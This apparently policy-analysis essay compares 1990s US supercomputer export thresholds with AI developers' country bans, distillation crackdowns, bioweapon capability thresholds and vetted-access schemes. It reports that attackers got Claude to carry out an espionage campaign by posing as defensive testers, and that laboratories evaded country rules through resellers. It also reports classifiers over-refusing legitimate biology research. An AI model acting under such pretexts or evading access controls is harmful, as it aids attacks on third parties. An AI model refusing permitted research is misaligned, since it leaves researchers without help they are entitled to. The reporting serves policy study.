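The US government set export thresholds for computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's design. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS until February 1994. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The table is based on *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

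| Tier | Countries | Licence required in January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 for military buyers or suspected weapons programmes |
| 4 | States such as Iran, Iraq and Libya | Exports essentially prohibited |

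In tier 3, exporters could not determine their duties from a published number alone, because the limit also depended on the buyer. They had to decide whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the US government had. Licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Sellers then sent computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

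Congress took part of the decision back from exporters. Under a law for the 1998 fiscal year, they had to tell Commerce before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and agencies had ten days to object. The government dropped the separate military limit in August 2000. By then the limit for tier 3 was rising fast:

| Announced | Limit for tier 3 |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) |
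| Before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

By GAO's count, the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, which means that it doubled about every ten months.

### How officials chose the numbers

Officials mostly set the limit just above the speed they expected widely sold computers to reach. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Defense Department officials said the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and what the government could control, rather than any military use.

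Officials had good reason to consider what a buyer could get elsewhere, but availability doesn't measure how much harm the buyer could do. Officials could also misjudge the market. They based the 190,000 figure on an industry prediction that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server.

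The law required the president to justify each increase by examining what other countries could supply, all the military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 of 172 known military uses, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made a similar complaint about the next increase. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The department later replied that a complete list was impractical because there were too many military uses and they changed too fast.

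A single speed threshold was a poor guide to danger. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that the value of a fast computer to a nuclear programme depended on the weapon's complexity and, above all, on data from past tests. A new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. China stood to gain the most from faster machines, especially if a treaty banned all tests. The same computer could therefore help some countries in a tier much more than others.

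Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for tier 3 was 28,000, and it called the controls ineffective for that reason. Two years later it opposed raising the limit, partly because some countries had trouble building clusters and a higher limit would let them buy better machines ready-made. The State Department thought clustering had made control futile, while a Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match a single fast machine. Clusters were probably a usable but inferior substitute, which would have weakened the controls without making them worthless.

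MTOPS did not measure speed well, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second, adjusted for the type of processor). Officials could not document why they had set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need no licence under the new limit.

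The limit became outdated even with a better formula, and in 2011 the government moved to raise it again, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The US limits on AI chips in 2026 use another measure of speed.

### What the delay was worth

Supporters of the encryption controls argued that delay was valuable in itself. A State Department official quoted by the Ninth Circuit said that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets, including terrorists and drug smugglers, to hide their communications. In 1996, President Clinton determined that exports could do harm even where foreign firms sold comparable products, and that the government could not debate the question publicly without revealing secrets. He therefore exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability.

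His claim is plausible. Many people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak encryption in standard products may have kept some messages readable for years after stronger encryption existed. But outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the controls preserved, because the evidence is secret.

Delaying access to fast computers by a few years may well have mattered, though GAO could find no government study of how much. GAO found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency judged that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. According to another government assessment that year, fast computers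 could replace live weapons tests, which the United States might otherwise observe.

The Defense Department argued in 2006 that many exported computers would soon be obsolete because computers last only three to six years. GAO answered that a computer the United States no longer finds useful could still help another country's military.

The licence requirement also blocked few sales. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. Licences usually restricted where the buyer could keep the computer and how the buyer could use it, and American officials were supposed to check. By January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding, because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. When inspectors did visit, they could confirm where a computer was but not what it was used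 for.

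## Refusing customers by country and ownership

The computer controls of the 1990s combined a limit on computing speed with a list of countries. AI developers also use country lists, but they apply them regardless of a model's capability, so a customer in an excluded country may not use even the weakest model.

### Country lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where customers may use its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. It may suspend anyone who uses the API from an unlisted country or offers access there. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside the supported countries.

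China is one of the unlisted countries. Its government had long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models through the API until OpenAI cut them off in July 2024. No government had ordered the cutoff, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for it, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. By September 2025 it was refusing companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported.

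A country list is a poor way to exclude a terrorist group because its members may live anywhere. An al-Qaeda member in Marseille would pass a location check. OpenAI also lists Afghanistan as a supported country, although the United States put the Taliban, who now govern it, under terrorism sanctions in 2002.

### The ownership rule

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies with owners in excluded countries. Such owners had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new terms exclude any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an excluded jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. A Singapore firm therefore loses access if a Beijing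 company owns 60% of it. With a 40% stake, the firm would pass the percentage test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if its ownership structure left it under Chinese control.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could end up serving the military. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American and allied companies. Neither reason depends on how capable the model is. The first is a version of the argument from distrust, applied to a company because of who can give it orders, and the second also protects Anthropic's business.

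An executive said the rule cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). OpenAI had imposed its own block a year earlier, though Semafor described Anthropic's rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The ownership test was new, and it applies to organisations, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French company can still use Claude at work. A US order of June 2026, by contrast, barred people from two models because they were foreigners.

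In February 2026 Anthropic tightened enforcement by announcing stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Sanctions on terrorist groups

A company that relaxes its own country list must still obey sanctions law. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly give material support to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. Material support includes services and expert advice as well as money and weapons, and the penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The Treasury Department also lists people and groups with whom Americans may not do business, and it can fine a company that deals with them unknowingly. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties together own 50% or more.

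These laws have no capability threshold either. An American company may not sell Islamic State even a weak chatbot. But a terrorist group is unlikely to open an account in its own name.

Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, which had done little more than let Islamic State use platforms that were open to anyone. People commonly take the same view of search engines. A court might rule differently if an AI agent had carried out part of the attack, since the decision relied partly on the platforms' passivity.

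### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, shortly after announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. It later attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002, and published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked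 cyber campaign* that the attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added new classifiers.

Outside researchers doubted the figure of 80 to 90%. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to comply more than anyone else can. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to check its account. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

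Even if the figure is right, it does not measure uplift, because hackers already automated much of their work with ordinary software. But these doubts matter little for judging country lists. If the attribution is correct, a group working for an excluded state had obtained access, and Anthropic detected the group only because of how it used that access.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. One was a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Russia is also an excluded country. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Checking the customer's country and owners would not have helped, because the key belonged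 to a legitimate customer.

These are cases that Anthropic caught and considered notable. Nobody knows how many groups gave up when they saw the country list, or how many got in unnoticed, so the cases don't show what share of excluded groups gain access anyway (e in the rule for deciding).

Country rules let a developer close an account without proving misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts that researchers in state-supported programmes had used to study toxins. Its safety classifiers had allowed most of the work because the same research could lead to painkillers or poisons, but evading the regional limits was enough to justify the bans.

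### Accusations of copying Claude

The largest known evasion of the country rules involved companies that wanted training data. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. In June, Anthropic made the same accusation against the technology group Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, described in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

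| Accused firm | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three February firms |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | See above |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba figures cover 22 April to 5 June and average about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might have as many, so a single account would not stand out. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. It says request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved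 to it within 24 hours.

Most of the accounts came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

The accused firms have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded when the state-owned Global Times reported Anthropic's distillation accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.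 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

China's commerce ministry responded that the claims were groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common. It calls the method legitimate and says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models, but it objects to the false accounts and to copying without permission.

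The evidence that firms collected answers is stronger than the evidence that those answers improved their models. In July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and that some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. A count of exchanges cannot settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how much the student model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these firms and cites distillation as a reason for tighter controls on chips.

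Some of the best evidence on the value of Claude's answers to other laboratories comes from a delay at Z.AI. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who attributed the delay partly to improved American safeguards against distillation. If losing Claude's answers contributed to the delay, they were probably useful to Z.AI. They were not indispensable, since on 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

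Late detection is a bigger problem with distillation than with hacking, because a laboratory that loses its accounts can still train on the answers it has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer said in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that distillation is appealing because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. Distillation can preserve selected skills of the larger model, though not all of them, in a model that is cheaper to run.

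Withholding a model from the public seems to have worked better than excluding countries. In September Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, though the laboratories may have preferred easier targets.

### Who loses access

Country rules exclude far more people than just members of the groups that worry governments. In *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked why the company still blocked Syrians after reports that sanctions had ended. Another user replied that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a user in Hong Kong complained that OpenAI was blocking access without involvement from the Hong Kong or Chinese governments.

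Anthropic's data partly supports the objection. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic replies that people with good intentions can still be ordered to cooperate with the state. This argument is persuasive for a Chinese technology company that could pass useful skills to the military, but weaker for a student who wants help with an essay, since the state would gain almost nothing from the student's account. For the weakest models, uplift is close to zero for nearly everyone, so a ban on them has mostly drawbacks.

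Another objection is that exclusion creates a market for substitutes. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) linked the absence of ChatGPT from China to the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. American companies are only partly responsible, because Beijing also blocked ChatGPT and would have given Chinese developers a protected market anyway. The effect may be clearer in other countries. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that customers began to question the reliability of American AI after the June 2026 order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide, and that these doubts created an opening for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Substitutes also help untrusted groups. The attackers who used ARTEX, for example, relied mostly on DeepSeek's models.

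Anthropic answers that the substitutes are less independent than they look, because the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on skills taken from American models. It argues that better enforcement should therefore slow these laboratories down, and adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Z.AI's delay gives some support to the claim about dependence, but a few months' delay is a small benefit from a rule that excludes whole countries. The delay matters more if the withheld model is dangerous, which is a reason to make such rules stricter as models become more capable.

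## Biological and chemical weapons: thresholds set by who gains

Country lists exclude customers from weak and strong models alike. For biological and chemical weapons, developers add restrictions once a model reaches a capability threshold, which they define largely by the kind of person the model could help. A model might cross a threshold because someone with a science degree could use it to make a known weapon, or because a well-funded team of experts could use it to design a new one.

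### The user and the weapon

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

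Anthropic has two similar thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards (the test reports it publishes with new models). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

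Google DeepMind set a single level in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches it if, in scenarios Google has chosen, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

| Level | Who gains | Weapon | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known | Adds safeguards before release and protects the weights from theft |
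| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or anyone if the model works alone | Novel; for a model working alone, also known | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not novel | Maintains classifiers, monitoring and security controls |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-funded teams with scientific training | Novel, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers on the threats |
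| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Not specified | Approves a safety case before release |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both cover novices seeking known weapons and experts seeking novel ones, but not experts seeking known weapons. When OpenAI planned safeguards for ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, its list of dangers did include experts who could make known threats more easily, according to *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. A trained microbiologist may gain from weaker models than a novice would, because the microbiologist can spot a model's mistakes and already has the manual skills. If so, a threshold defined by novices would be reached only after models could already help the microbiologist.

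Both companies also compare a model with the tools of a past year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for CB-2, rather than with the best substitute available now. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising as every company's models improve, but the uplift it measures differs from the uplift in the rule for deciding. If a published model already gives novices the same help, a new hosted model can still reach High, even though restricting the hosted model would prevent few attacks.

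The companies differ most at the upper level. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic doesn't promise to pause at CB-2. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly strong enough to stop a leading state's ordinary hacking operations, but says it cannot commit to this alone, because if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

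OpenAI may change its wording. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. At the end of October, OpenAI was still classifying new models as High or Critical.

### From a test score to a threshold

No developer can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon, so each tests parts of the work and infers the rest. Anthropic had experts probe its Mythos Preview model for dangerous help, ran uplift trials on virology protocols and catastrophic scenarios, and used automated tests for each threshold.

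Refusals can make a model's test score understate what it knows. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists with the same weights as its flagship GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it answers. OpenAI tested both versions on a set of biological risk questions developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra refused 29.2% of them and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Since the weights are identical, the 15-point gap comes from the limits, not from what the model learned in training. To avoid mistaking refusal for ignorance, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind's was 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

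Rosalind passed the High mark on three of four such tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. But passing a test doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. These tests are better at ruling danger out, because a model that fails questions any competent biologist can answer probably cannot guide a novice. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use the tests as evidence that it is safe.

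Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In a trial before the release, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training, but it applied the protections because it could not rule this out.

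OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. It had already announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach High. OpenAI reasoned that anyone making a weapon would need to keep asking questions for weeks or months, so its safeguards look for long patterns of suspicious use as well as single dangerous requests.

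The argument for this kind of precaution is that a mistaken release could contribute to a mass killing, while an unnecessary filter annoys some biologists. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the danger is. In the invented example used earlier, a restriction averts 400 deaths a year if the uplift is real. With a 25% chance that it is real, the restriction averts 100 expected deaths a year, and with a 1% chance, it averts four. A developer cannot rule out the danger in either case, but it might reasonably restrict the model only in the first. Developers that announce a precaution would help outsiders by also giving a rough probability that the danger is real.

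The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disputes how much is at stake, because its author expects small-scale misuse of a hosted model to come to light first, so the developer can withdraw the model before large-scale misuse occurs. Like Alexander's case for waiting, this argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology. The commentary also complains that OpenAI is very unclear about how much assurance its safeguards against misuse must provide, which is a problem whatever the stakes.

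The people who make these judgments mostly work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not guarantee a review. OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and spread the work on biological risk across other units, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, on the Russian site iXBT. Anthropic has gone a little further towards outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice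 of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

### What happened when novices used a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

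So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. If ten people in the AI group had succeeded instead of four, compared with five in the internet group, chance could still have explained the difference.

The researchers pooled results across the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to about 2.6 times as likely.

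A modest effect on each task could compound over a whole project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The number of people who finished the core sequence does not show such an increase, but it is too small to rule one out.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, at least under its conditions. It therefore weakens the case that ChatGPT agent, released that summer, had High capability, though OpenAI had never claimed to know that it did. The trial is much weaker evidence about models released a year later. It also does not cover trained teams, who start with the practical skills that novices lack, or a determined group that keeps trying for years.

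Studies of written and computer-based work, including Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The effects are probably larger because a novice can copy a correct answer from the screen, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the experience to notice when an experiment is going wrong. Laboratory trials measure how well a person can use the model's knowledge, whereas written tests may mainly measure the knowledge itself.

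No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with novices and 2026 models. The main new evidence since February comes from developers' own exercises, which increasingly involve experts working at computers. Developers are therefore still applying the novice thresholds to 2026 models without a direct test of what those thresholds describe. A larger trial would help, but its models are likely to be out of date by the time researchers have recruited several hundred novices, trained them in safety and published the results.

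### Well-resourced teams and the June 2026 finding

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, blocks many requests on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

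Even the judgment on CB-1 was partly precautionary. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons.

A model can significantly help a well-resourced team without crossing CB-2, the threshold for such teams, because CB-2 requires the model to replace a rare specialist. Suppose a team needs six months to read the literature and do its calculations, and a model cuts this to two. That helps the team a great deal, but the model has not crossed CB-2 if the team still needs a leading specialist to recognise which of its plausible plans would fail.

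An exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, suggests that the models are roughly at this level. Expert teams worked for up to 16 hours on substitute problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which Anthropic attributed to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. The time savings are estimates by participants and graders, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but they are consistent with the model speeding up experts without replacing the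 best of them.

Anthropic changed the threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the June finding. The version introduced in March 2025 covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", and later wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The test is now whether a model can substitute for a leading specialist. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

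That description is hard to accept in full. A model can help a team more easily than it can replace a specialist, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors. The company may have had good reasons for the rewording, since almost any useful tool helps an expert team to some degree, and a threshold that every new model crosses is useless. But outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed CB-2 under its previous wording.

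The new wording also fits poorly with the decision rule. Suppose a pandemic would kill ten million people, and a model raises a team's chance of causing it by a tenth of a percentage point, though the team still needs the specialist. One attempt with the model then adds 10,000 expected deaths. By that measure, a model well short of CB-2 can be worth restricting.

In practice, Anthropic did restrict this one. Fable 5 came with new biology and chemistry classifiers on top of those Anthropic already used for CB-1, and only selected partners received Mythos 5. Crossing CB-2 would mainly have required wider protections of this kind, so the formal decision probably changed less than it seems to. It would matter more if Anthropic later wanted to loosen the classifiers or offer Mythos more widely.

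In September, Anthropic made the same split decision for Opus 5.5, judging that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it again judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the November decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He doubts that the method will detect when someone finds a way around the models' remaining failures. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, saying it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out from a published score which side of CB-2 a model is on, whereas an exporter in the 1990s could count the bits in a key.

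### Fuller access for vetted biologists

Classifiers that block would-be attackers also block researchers. When Fable 5 was released, it passed blocked biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and thezvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In August 2026, Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the version before it but still refuses most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

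For those tasks, developers offer trusted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a Life Sciences Verification Program through which organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The company outlined the idea in 2024, when it planned to judge applicants on their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of what they wanted to do.

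OpenAI's scheme centres on the model Rosalind, which first appeared in April 2026 with customers including Amgen and Moderna. To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper governance and access controls. OpenAI also verifies the business unless the applicant is a government body. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must allow only authorised staff to use the model, and a qualified person must review its output before it informs an experiment or a publication. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, which supports developers of defences against pandemics.

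These schemes combine actor-based and use-based restrictions. Vetting gives a laboratory access to more of the model, but Rosalind still refuses anyone's requests for help making biological weapons. This division seems sensible, because a vaccine researcher has good reason to ask about dangerous viruses but almost none to ask for help making a weapon.

Vetting is better at excluding novices than trained people with bad intentions, who may have real degrees and employers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that they included state-backed research groups. Checking credentials would not settle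 such cases, or that of the toxin researchers whose accounts Anthropic banned in May, so developers also have to monitor what approved customers do.

A developer can also leave a gap in its own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded an assessment it had published in February, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the exchanges were probably harmless, but Anthropic had treated its leading models as needing these classifiers since May 2025 and did not apply them to a large group of users.

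## What AI models give terrorist groups

Terrorists mostly attack with guns, bombs, knives and vehicles, which the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons do not cover. AI developers set usage policies and run content tests to try to stop their models from helping with such attacks. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism in its tests of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions it as a scenario for testers. Neither company defines extremism in its card, and Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage.

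### A test of 27 models

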